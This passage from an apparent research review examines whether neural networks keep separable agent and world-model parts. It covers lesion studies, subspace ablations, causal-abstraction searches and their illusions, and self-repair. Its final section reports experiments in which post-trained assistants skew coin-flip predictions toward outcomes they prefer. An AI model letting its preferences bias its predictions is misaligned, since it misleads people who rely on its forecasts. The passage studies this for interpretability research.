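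Each problem came in two versions with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". In one physical task, the model had to say whether a surface absorbs or reflects light, and the two versions described charcoal and a steel knife blade. The team scored each neuron's importance to a task by

$$\left(z^{\text{original}} - z^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z},$$

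where $z$ is the neuron's activation on each version and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original version's answer. A neuron scores highly if it responds differently to the two versions and the answer depends on that response. For each task, the team selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or between about 1,300 and 2,500 per model. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their selected neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%.

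The team then took the neurons selected for one task and disabled them during another. They did this by giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results for each domain were:

| Domain | Drop from disabling neurons for other tasks in this domain | Drop in other domains from disabling this domain's neurons | Drop in this domain from disabling other domains' neurons |
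|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and reasoning show a double dissociation. Disabling the language neurons harmed language much more than reasoning, and disabling the reasoning neurons did the opposite, so the models can't be using a single pool of capacity for both. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because neither of its differences was statistically significant.

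The way the team disabled neurons exaggerates some of these contrasts. Activations from the alternative version push the model towards the wrong answer, which is more damaging than removing information. The method may also barely disturb the neurons it is supposed to disable. A neuron that tracks singular and plural nouns may have the same activation for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, so swapping one for the other would do nothing. We would then expect arithmetic to survive even if it depended on that neuron.

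A control experiment in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, largely answers this objection. When Han and colleagues set the language neurons to zero, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by only 0.7 points in other domains. The corresponding drops were 6.2 and 0.7 points for the formal reasoning neurons, and 3.7 and 0.6 points for the physical reasoning neurons. The lesions were therefore still selective, but much less damaging than the main results suggest.

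The team's method for choosing neurons can find those that carry the difference between two versions of a problem but miss those that do the same work for both, and zeroing doesn't fix this. A neuron that helps to read every number might be essential for arithmetic, but it scores zero if it responds equally to both versions of a sum. The method could therefore find small specialised parts in a network that, like the digestive system in Chater's example about food allergies, relies mostly on shared ones. The results of larger lesions are consistent with this. When the team disabled the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points outside it.

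Other controls tested whether the groups of neurons merely reflected the wording of the problems. The team sorted the tasks into four groups by their shared neurons, and these groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by the similarity of their text gave a score of at most 0.39, even with a model designed to compare the meanings of sentences.

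Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. From this they conclude that the separation depends on being able to solve the problems. This control is less convincing than the comparison of wording, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little difference for the method to detect.

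If the simulator view is right, losing the ability to simulate agents should impair predictions about people but not about objects. The study's closest test of this is its physical and social tasks, and the social lesions showed the expected pattern only weakly. The social tasks mostly required the model to infer what somebody else felt, wanted or believed, and none required it to pursue a goal of its own. Even a perfect result would therefore have separated two kinds of prediction rather than an agent from a world model.

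### Separate neurons and separate subspaces

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate parts at three levels. Suppose that a network needs a number $x$ to choose actions and a number $y$ to predict observations, and that it stores them in two neurons. It could do so in several ways:

| First neuron | Second neuron | What separates $x$ from $y$ |
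|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $y$ | Looking at single neurons |
| $x + y$ | $x - y$ | Rotating the axes by 45 degrees |
| $x + y$ | $y$ | A general linear transformation |

In the second row, removing either neuron would damage both functions. But changing $x$ moves the two neurons the same way, and changing $y$ moves them opposite ways. These two directions of change are at right angles, so a rotation can line up one axis with each. In the last row, changing $x$ moves only the first neuron, while changing $y$ moves both equally. These directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it cannot line up one axis with each. Subtracting the second neuron from the first still recovers $x$.

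For a whole network, Saha and colleagues multiply the activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first two blocks are for the two functions, and the third holds everything else. At the level of neurons, $Q$ can only reorder the neurons. At the level of rotated subspaces, $Q$ must satisfy $Q^\top Q = I$, which preserves lengths and angles. At the level of general linear subspaces, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. Each level includes the one before it.

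The researchers trained $Q$ so that each of the first two blocks contained enough information for a simple readout to do its task. To test the result, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the remaining values back into ordinary activations, and let the network continue running. They then measured its accuracy on new trials.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the drops in accuracy on each task when the lesion targets that task, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the drops when the lesion targets the other task. The double dissociation index is

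$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\big).$$

The index subtracts the worst side effect from the weaker of the two intended effects, so a large intended effect from one lesion cannot make up for poor selectivity in the other. If the index is positive, $s_1$ is larger than $c_1$ and $s_2$ is larger than $c_2$. Each lesioned copy then does better than the other on one task, a condition that Schmidt and Biafora's proof requires to rule out a single resource.

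Saha and colleagues trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Intact networks were 87.2% accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops were 0.364 and 0.314, and the largest unintended drop was 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A network that guesses would be right half the time, so the highest index we could expect here is about 0.37.

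### Separation that single neurons do not show

The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Yang and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks with softplus units, whose outputs are never negative, developed separate groups of neurons for different tasks. Networks with tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, did not. Saha and colleagues found the same difference between single neurons, but not between subspaces:

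| Level | Index with softplus units | Index with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An automated search for a better way to divide the tanh neurons raised their index only to 0.08. These networks had a real division between the two tasks, but lesions to neurons couldn't reveal it. If removing neurons failed to dissociate acting from predicting, that would therefore be weak evidence for the mixed view. A low index at any level could also mean that the search failed. With softplus units, the index was slightly lower for general linear subspaces than for rotated ones. Every rotation is also a general linear transformation, so the search must have missed at least one better answer.

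A flexible enough search might create a division that the network doesn't have. To check for this, the researchers gave the motion and colour networks random transformations that stretched space as much as the trained ones, and the average index was below 0.001. When they shuffled the right answers before training $Q$, it was 0.010. The method also didn't divide every pair of tasks. For example, comparing two stimuli after a delay requires the same comparison as the task without a delay, plus memory. The highest index for that pair was 0.05 with softplus units and zero with tanh units. On the planner view, predicting and acting are related in the same way, so a planner could get an index near zero even if its world model and policy were perfectly separate.

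Removing everything outside the two specialised subspaces of the motion and colour networks reduced accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so the networks had shared parts as well as separate ones. The index measures only how selective the separate parts are.

### Removing what a probe finds

The same networks show that a probe can be a poor guide to which directions to lesion. For each network, Saha and colleagues found the direction in its activations that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for the colour. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation. A third direction predicted almost perfectly which of the two the network had to report. But removing any one of the three changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

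The networks evidently encoded the same information in other directions too. The index for motion and colour kept rising until each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, out of 256. If an experimenter removed a single direction that predicted a network's next action and saw no change in its behaviour, they could wrongly conclude that the network had no separate policy.

Saha and colleagues also studied pretrained vision and language models. According to the abstract, these models show dissociations "under subspace ablation", but the tests measure how well each subspace retrieves similar items. For the vision models, they redrew 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in one subspace showed the same scene, and whether its nearest neighbours in the other had the same style.

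In the vision model Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did, while those in the content subspace shared its content about five times as often as those in the style subspace. When the researchers could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1. Language models gave similar results for grammar and meaning.

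These results show that a linear transformation can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the models use them separately, since nobody removed a subspace and observed a model lose one ability. Saha and colleagues suggest trying this next, for example by testing whether a model can still judge textures without its content subspace.

### An index that measured the size of the lesion

Some people lose the ability to read after a brain injury but can still write, and others have the opposite problem. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) looked for a similar dissociation in small language models but withdrew the main behavioural measures, for reasons that apply to many other lesion experiments.

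In this study, a model "comprehends" a word if it gives the word a higher probability than a competitor, and "produces" it if the word is the model's most likely continuation. For words that the model processes as single units, a model that produces a word must also comprehend it, because the most likely continuation is more likely than any competitor. So no lesion could leave a model able to produce such a word but not comprehend it, regardless of the model's internal structure.

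Saldaña Ulloa then removed parts of the models one at a time and compared the damage to each ability. Let $x$ be the damage to comprehension and $y$ the damage to production. The index of selectivity was based on the difference $x - y$, which is related to the total damage by

$$\operatorname{cov}(x - y,\; x + y) = \operatorname{var}(x) - \operatorname{var}(y).$$

If production damage varies much more than comprehension damage, then comprehension damage minus production damage mostly reflects the size of the lesion. Suppose a small lesion does 1 unit of damage to comprehension and 5 to production, while a large one does 2 and 500. The differences are −4 and −498, so the large lesion appears far more selective simply because it did more damage.

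In GPT-2, the largest damage to production was more than 100 times the median. Saldaña Ulloa tried three ways of putting the two kinds of damage on the same scale, but each resulting index correlated with total damage at between −0.88 and −0.97. Using ranks instead of amounts removed the correlation, but chance alone could then produce a difference in ranks of 0.96 out of a possible 1, so the test could not distinguish any lesion from chance.

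Another test was whether lesions that harmed comprehension also tended to harm production. They did, but the two scores shared a term. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the log probabilities of the right word, its competitor and the model's most likely word. The comprehension score was $a - b$ and the production score was $a - c$, so any lesion that made the right word less likely reduced both. Changes in $a$ accounted for 57% of the variation in comprehension damage and 96% in production damage. Removing the shared term eliminated about two-thirds of the association, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the result.

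Acting and predicting are easier to measure separately, because a generative model assigns probabilities to its next action and to the observation that follows at different points in the sequence. As with edits, the experimenter has to fix the action before testing the prediction. Comparing lesioned copies on one task at a time exposes resource artefacts and also avoids the problem of scale.

### Networks in states they never met in training

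A lesion can also make the rest of a network behave strangely. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time to zero. They used another language model to check 112,426 responses for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

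Lesions to the attention mechanism produced a different mixture of symptoms from lesions to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. But the damaged models didn't closely resemble human patients. They got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of responses, compared with 10.9% of the human samples. Trouble finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' responses and 22.2% of the human samples.

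Roll and colleagues warn that a lesion can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training. They therefore treat the symptoms as results of a "controlled stress test", not as evidence of what the missing part normally does. In a smaller check, they replaced weights with their average value instead of zero and got similar results. The choice of zero is therefore less likely to explain the symptoms, but averaging the weights also puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Han and colleagues reduced the problem by using activations from real inputs, although mixing activations from two inputs may create a combination that no single input would produce.

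An experimenter could easily mistake repetition for a loss of agency, because acting often requires a long series of outputs, while a test of prediction may need only one word. After one lesion, a model asked to describe a scene wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. Such a model would fail at any long task, even if its goals and world knowledge were intact. Roll and colleagues found that some of these loops disappeared when they sampled words more randomly and penalized repetition. Experimenters should therefore check that an apparent loss of agency persists under different sampling settings, and compare acting with predictions of similar length.

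### Lesions to acting and predicting

One experiment comes fairly close to lesioning a network's choices while measuring its predictions. *Reading the Room* (2026) examined a network whose recurrent world model updates an internal state at each step, and found a direction in that state that tracks "confusion". Removing this direction changed the agent's choice of route 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random directions. On two other measures, removing it had no more effect than removing a random direction. The paper concludes that the direction identifies states where the model's predictions are unreliable but does not cause the unreliability.

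This looks like a single dissociation, because choices changed without a matching change in the reliability of predictions. But a confusion signal is only one thing an agent might use to choose. The experiment also lacks the opposite lesion, which would change the predictions but leave intact the ability to choose well from them.

Other studies have removed information that an agent might use to plan. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that learn new tasks from experience recorded in their input. The researchers stopped a transformer from attending to the places between its current position and its goal while it chose a move. They concluded from this and other tests that it did not choose by planning a path. A lesion to such a network's knowledge of those places might leave its actions intact, which would show only that the agent wasn't using that part of its world model.

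Taufeeque and colleagues erased the Sokoban agent's memory of the previous step in individual channels. The agent's long-term planning depended mainly on the channels that hold its plan. Those channels combine choices with their expected results, so removing them cannot separate an agent from a world model.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested a transformer that solves Sudoku on boards where two squares each had only one possible digit. Disabling the neurons for one square reduced the probability the model gave to its correct digit by 0.59, but barely affected the other square. The lesion was unusually precise, but the evidence has a similar limitation because filling in a square is both a move and a prediction about the solution.

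Robotics papers often use "ablation" in another sense, to mean training a new system without one of its ingredients. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), for example, a robot trained without the reward for accurate predictions had a success rate 1.1 percentage points lower than the original's in one set of tests and 5.1 points lower in another. Learning to predict evidently helped the robot learn to act. But the two robots use separately trained networks, which may be organized differently, so comparing them can't show what each part of the original does.

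Saha and colleagues' method could provide a more direct test. An experimenter could train one subspace to contain what a language model needs to predict the result of a given move, and another to contain what it needs to choose between moves when their results are already available. The experimenter would then remove each subspace in turn and measure how accurate the model's predictions are and how often it chooses the move that those predictions imply is best. If choices are judged against the model's own predictions, a planner with separate parts could get a high index.

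## Whether the method finds the separation or creates it

A search that adjusts subspaces until they pass a test may find a division that already exists in the network, or it may create one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that an effect can reflect the intervention procedure itself. The problem is easiest to examine in causal abstraction, the theory behind many of these searches, which compares a network with a simple diagram of variables. The diagram describes the network if swapping the internal states that match its variables between two runs changes the output as the diagram implies.

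### One swap, step by step

Suppose a key is behind one of two doors and a coin is behind the other. An agent has instructions to fetch one of them. It chooses a door and predicts what is behind the left-hand door. Our diagram has a "world state" node, which records where the key is, and a "goal" node, which records which object the agent is trying to fetch. The choice depends on both nodes, while the prediction depends only on the world state.

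| | World state | Goal | Chosen door | Prediction for left-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Key on left | Key | Left | Key |
| Run 2 | Key on right | Coin | Left | Coin |
| Run 1 with Run 2's world state | Key on right | Key | Right | Coin |
| Run 1 with Run 2's goal | Key on left | Coin | Right | Key |

To test the goal node, an experimenter gives the network the input from Run 1, replaces the activations that supposedly hold the goal with their values from Run 2, and lets the network continue. The network should choose the right-hand door and still predict a key behind the left-hand one. Both original runs end at the left-hand door, so the network can't pass by repeating either run's choice. The experimenter repeats this with many pairs of inputs and reports how often the output matches the diagram, which we can call the swap accuracy.

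Usually nobody knows in advance which activations hold the goal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural diagram of this computation has one node for each pair. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these nodes, but they found counterparts to the nodes after rotating the space of activations.

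A method called distributed alignment search learns such rotations. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be a layer's activations in the two runs, and let $\varphi$ be an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates. The experimenter reserves one block of coordinates for the world state and another for the goal. Swapping the goal then gives

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(z_1^{\text{world}},\; z_2^{\text{goal}},\; z_1^{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad z_i = \varphi(h_i).$$

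The search begins with an arbitrary $\varphi$ and adjusts it so that the network is more likely to produce the output the diagram implies after each swap. The network's weights stay fixed, but the search favors any $\varphi$ that makes these outputs more likely, whether or not the network normally works as the diagram describes.

### Fitting almost any network to almost any diagram

Imagine a layer that keeps only two numbers. The number $w$ is 1 if the key is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $a$ is 1 if the agent will choose the left-hand door and −1 if it will choose the right. The layer no longer stores the goal. But the product $wa$ is 1 whenever the agent wants the key and −1 whenever it wants the coin, so an experimenter can use

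$$\varphi(w, a) = (w,\, wa)$$

and label the second coordinate "goal". To swap the world state, the experimenter changes $w$, keeps the product, and converts back to the original numbers. The conversion works out which door the agent should now choose, and the rest of the network merely reports it. Every swap in the table succeeds, although $\varphi$ does the work that the diagram attributes to the network. Geiger and colleagues build a similar example from logic gates.

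Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works very generally. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
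- The network has room for all the diagram's nodes, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If $\varphi$ may be any invertible function, then any diagram that solves the same task fits such a network perfectly. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so $\varphi$ can compute the correct value of every node. Its inverse can then map node values to activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption that no information about the input is lost, if we ignore rounding.

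They also tested whether an experimenter could learn such functions in practice, using a reversible neural network as $\varphi$. On the task with two pairs of objects, they achieved a swap accuracy above 80% on a small network with random weights. They then gave language models sentences in which the model had to name the recipient of an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the answer is Juana. Using a diagram with one inner node, which recorded the order of the names, they reached 100% swap accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. None of these untrained models could do the task, and the two smallest never learned it even with full training.

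The result has practical limits. Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in $\varphi$'s training data. It also stayed at about 50%, with every kind of function, for one diagram of the task with pairs, in which the network copies the first object before making any comparison. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too weak to find the function that the theorem guarantees.

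With rotations, by contrast, swap accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end of training. This suggests that rotations detect something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and swap accuracy with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

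### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score, even when the experimenter uses no elaborate functions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates.

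They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different diagrams for computing XOR and looking for matching places in the network. They found 159 matches with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each diagram.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from diagrams. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four gates. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, which may also reduce the number of competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues did not test language models, but they think anyone who expects the competing explanations to disappear at scale needs to show why.

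The network that stores $w$ and $a$ has this problem too. It fits the diagram with a world state and a goal if $\varphi$ may take products. It also fits a diagram with a world state and a chosen door, which requires no $\varphi$. An experimenter who tested only the diagram with a goal would not learn that a simpler one also fits.

### Pathways the network does not normally use

A search limited to rotations can still be misled. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

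$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network's output normally depends on its input only through the third hidden unit. The first unit also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on an input of 1 and copies in the activations from an input of 5, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5. The experimenter seems to have found where the network stores its input, but the intervention actually changed the output by using information from the first unit to activate the second.

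Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2, on the task of working out who received an object. A learned direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Copying the entire layer should have done at least as much if the layer carried this information, but it increased the preference by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, passed the same check. It shifted the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

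Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, part of the direction for the third unit doesn't affect the output, because changes to the second and third units can cancel. Removing that part leaves a fifth of the effect, so the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, even though the third unit is the one that carries the signal. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything.

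Wu and colleagues are right about the check, but they don't explain why copying one direction in a layer should change the output more than copying the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the two systematically. To a first approximation, if we divide a layer's activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying them all. If copying the whole layer shifts the output by 1 and copying one part shifts it by 3, copying the rest must shift it by about −2. So the part's larger effect doesn't mean it isolates the concept better.

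Tanyel and Ayvaz tested learned directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, the directions had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. Most of this excess came from a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the directions just before the output typically came within about 3% of that effect. Testing on new examples often failed to reveal the excess, because it appeared in those examples too.

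The same weakness appears when researchers deliberately plant alternatives. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls any part of a network a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive in a given context but affects behaviour after an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found that the search exploits hidden pathways when they are easier to use than the natural mechanism. On a subject-verb agreement task, they dominated at most 7% of successful swaps in GPT-2, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

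The false connection does not need an inactive part either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". They then learned a linear function through which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb in Pythia-1B. The function joined a direction that distinguishes genders to another that controls verbs, though there is no reason for the model to connect them.

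They found a more plausible false feature in Llama 3.1 8B, where a two-dimensional subspace seemed to hold the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Removing this subspace reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random ones made no difference on average. They found it using functions slightly more flexible than rotations, which had failed to find the carried 1. They also proved that rotations can create such false features, though under stricter conditions.

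A false goal node of this kind could be hard to spot. Suppose the search combines a direction that distinguishes "fetch the key" from "fetch the coin" with one that pushes the agent towards the right-hand door. If the key is on the left and the coin is on the right, swapping the goal from key to coin sends the agent right and leaves its prediction unchanged, as the diagram requires and as we would hope to see in a separable network. If the key is on the right and the coin is on the left, the same swap should send the agent left, but the false node still sends it right. The experimenter therefore has to test each goal with each world state.

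### Ablations that later layers hide

Edits can make an unimportant direction look important, while ablation can hide a component's importance if other components compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer often compensated within the same run, without retraining. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation after single attention heads were removed, across several models and a wide range of text.

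A model can compensate for a removed part without a spare part taking over. *The Hydra Effect* also found that some late layers reduce the score of the model's top-ranked next word. Suppose such a layer always subtracts 60% of a word's score. If one attention head contributes 10 points and other parts contribute 5, the word ends up with 6 of its 15 points. Without the head, it ends up with 2 of its 5. Removing the head therefore lowers the final score by only 4 points, even though the head contributed 10 and nothing replaced it.

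*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) links the appearance of self-repair to such counterweights, and measures how an ablation's effect varies with its dose, meaning how far it moves the network's activations. Setting a component to zero and setting it to its average can deliver very different doses, some of them outside the normal range. An experimenter should therefore try several doses before concluding that a component doesn't matter.

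Compensation could also create a false dissociation. Suppose a network uses one part both for choosing and for predicting, and later layers make up for its loss when the network predicts but not when it chooses. Removing the part would harm only the choices, so the part would look like a piece of a separate agent. To check for this, the experimenter could look for components that become more important after the removal and remove those too.

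### What each control blocks

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted functions. They grant that a network implements a diagram in a minimal sense whenever some function makes the swaps work, but argue that not every such diagram explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs and after further training. For instance, if a network has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the method in the diagram, it should be able to compare arrows once it can recognise them.

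This standard leads to several controls:

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations or other linear functions | Functions that do the network's work, such as the product $wa$ | Hidden pathways and falsely joined directions |
| Test with new names, objects and layouts | Functions that memorise particular inputs | Exaggerated effects that all examples share |
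| Repeat the search on untrained networks | Success that does not depend on anything the network learned | False connections between directions that training produced |
| Repeat the search with shuffled labels, and try random directions | Success that comes from the fitting procedure, or that any typical direction would have | A real distinction joined to an unrelated output |
| Copy the whole layer | Effects larger than the network itself produces there | False nodes whose effects are of normal size |
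| Remove the matched subspace | Directions that the network does not need | Some real nodes fail, because other parts compensate |
| Recombine goals and world states from different runs | Copied answers and fixed pushes towards one action | Unrestricted functions, which can pass even this test |
| Fit rival diagrams with the same class of functions | Mistaking one of many good fits for the only one | Rivals that nobody thought of |

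*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats comparison with randomised networks as a formal hypothesis test, so a diagram has to fit the trained network better than chance would explain. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls on the trained network. Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the same effect with no real concept to find. Using a random direction with the same statistics as the network's activations tests whether any typical direction would change the output. A false feature might fail one test and pass the other.

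Recombination is the most useful control for separability because it tests whether one node can change while the other stays the same. It also catches a problem that Wu and colleagues found in another of Makelov's experiments, where the search learned a direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. The search could therefore succeed just by transferring the second fact's answer. In the doors example, the experimenter could also exclude one combination, such as wanting the coin when the key is on the right, from the data used to learn $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ captures separate nodes, it should still work on that combination.

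Real networks will rarely pass on every input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, recommend separating the inputs on which a diagram works well from the rest and looking for what distinguishes the two groups. For example, an agent might keep its goal separate from its map in familiar buildings but mix them elsewhere, and a single average would hide this difference. The division needs testing on new inputs, because otherwise an experimenter could make any diagram appear to work by excluding the inputs on which it fails.

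### A fact about the network or about a description of it?

On one view, separability always depends on how we choose to describe a network. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted functions, but the mathematics does not determine which class to use. Makelov and colleagues admit that even in their three-unit network the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden units swaps them. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an engineer can use some function to change an agent's goal without changing its predictions, it may not matter how strange the function is.

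The opposing view is that a strange function is part of the engineer's method rather than the network. When $\varphi$ multiplies $w$ by $a$, the layer itself doesn't store the goal, and the network can't use the product unless a later part computes it. There is more reason to think that a linear function describes the network itself, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of activations, so later layers can easily use whatever a linear function can read. Makelov and colleagues add that in a real network, unlike their toy one, the rotation that exchanges real and illusory directions would have to mix different components. The network's structure therefore makes some descriptions more natural than others.

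Both views are partly right. Network B has no separate entry for the floor, but the logarithms of its four entries contain a direction for it. Whether we find a separation depends on whether we look at entries or directions, but both results are facts about Network B. A claim of separability must therefore specify which functions are permitted, and whether it is true then depends on the network. Saha and colleagues, for example, report separate scores for neurons, rotations and general linear transformations.

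The choice of functions should then depend on what the claim is for. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a diagram and a network can agree under every corresponding intervention, and that this agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. Agreement may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output by editing activations, but not for developers who want to change an agent's goal by retraining it, because retraining changes the weights without using $\varphi$. If they train the agent to fetch coins and it starts predicting coins behind the wrong doors, its goal and world model were not separately modifiable by that method, even if the diagram fitted well before.

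## Whether an assistant's preferences alter its predictions

Post-training gives an AI assistant preferences that its base model lacked. If the agent and the world model are separately modifiable, those preferences shouldn't change how the model predicts events the Assistant doesn't control, such as a coin flip. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two tasks the Assistant must do. A world model that is independent of the agent should give

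$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads brings the liked task}) = P(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads brings the disliked task}) = 0.5.$$

Experimenters compare outcomes that the Assistant likes with outcomes it dislikes, and compare the post-trained model with its base model. Although they don't edit a goal, this comes close to the test missing from the editing experiments, in which nobody measured whether a new goal changes a network's predictions.

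### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of Claude's favourite tasks. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible, one of its least favourite. The message stops just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The missing word was part of the user's message, whereas post-training mostly teaches a model to write the Assistant's words.

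The result from a single prompt might only reflect a bias toward the word "heads". The team therefore made 50 variants by pairing each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked tasks and assigning heads and tails both ways. They counted only the probability the model gave to heads or tails. The post-trained model put substantially more than half of that probability on the liked outcome, while the base model typically put around 50% on it.

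### Replications in open models

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each of 100 pairs of tasks, one harmless and one harmful, appeared in four versions that varied which task came first and which one went with heads. The bias is the average of

$$P(\text{harmless outcome}) - P(\text{harmful outcome}),$$

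so a fair prediction scores 0, and a split of 75% to 25% scores 0.5. A model that says "heads" 60% of the time, whatever the tasks, scores 0.2 on half of the versions and −0.2 on the other half, which cancel out.

The base models scored close to zero, though Qwen 2.5 72B was a mild exception. Most post-trained models favoured the harmless outcome, and larger models in the same family generally did so more strongly. Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful outcome, for unknown reasons.

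Nguyen also asked six of the post-trained models directly which task in each pair they would prefer. They always chose the harmless task, but by different margins. Pairs with a larger margin tended to produce a larger coin bias, with a correlation of 0.46 across all six models. These models' coin biases ranged from 0.08 to 0.66, meaning they gave the harmless outcome a probability of between 54% and 83%.

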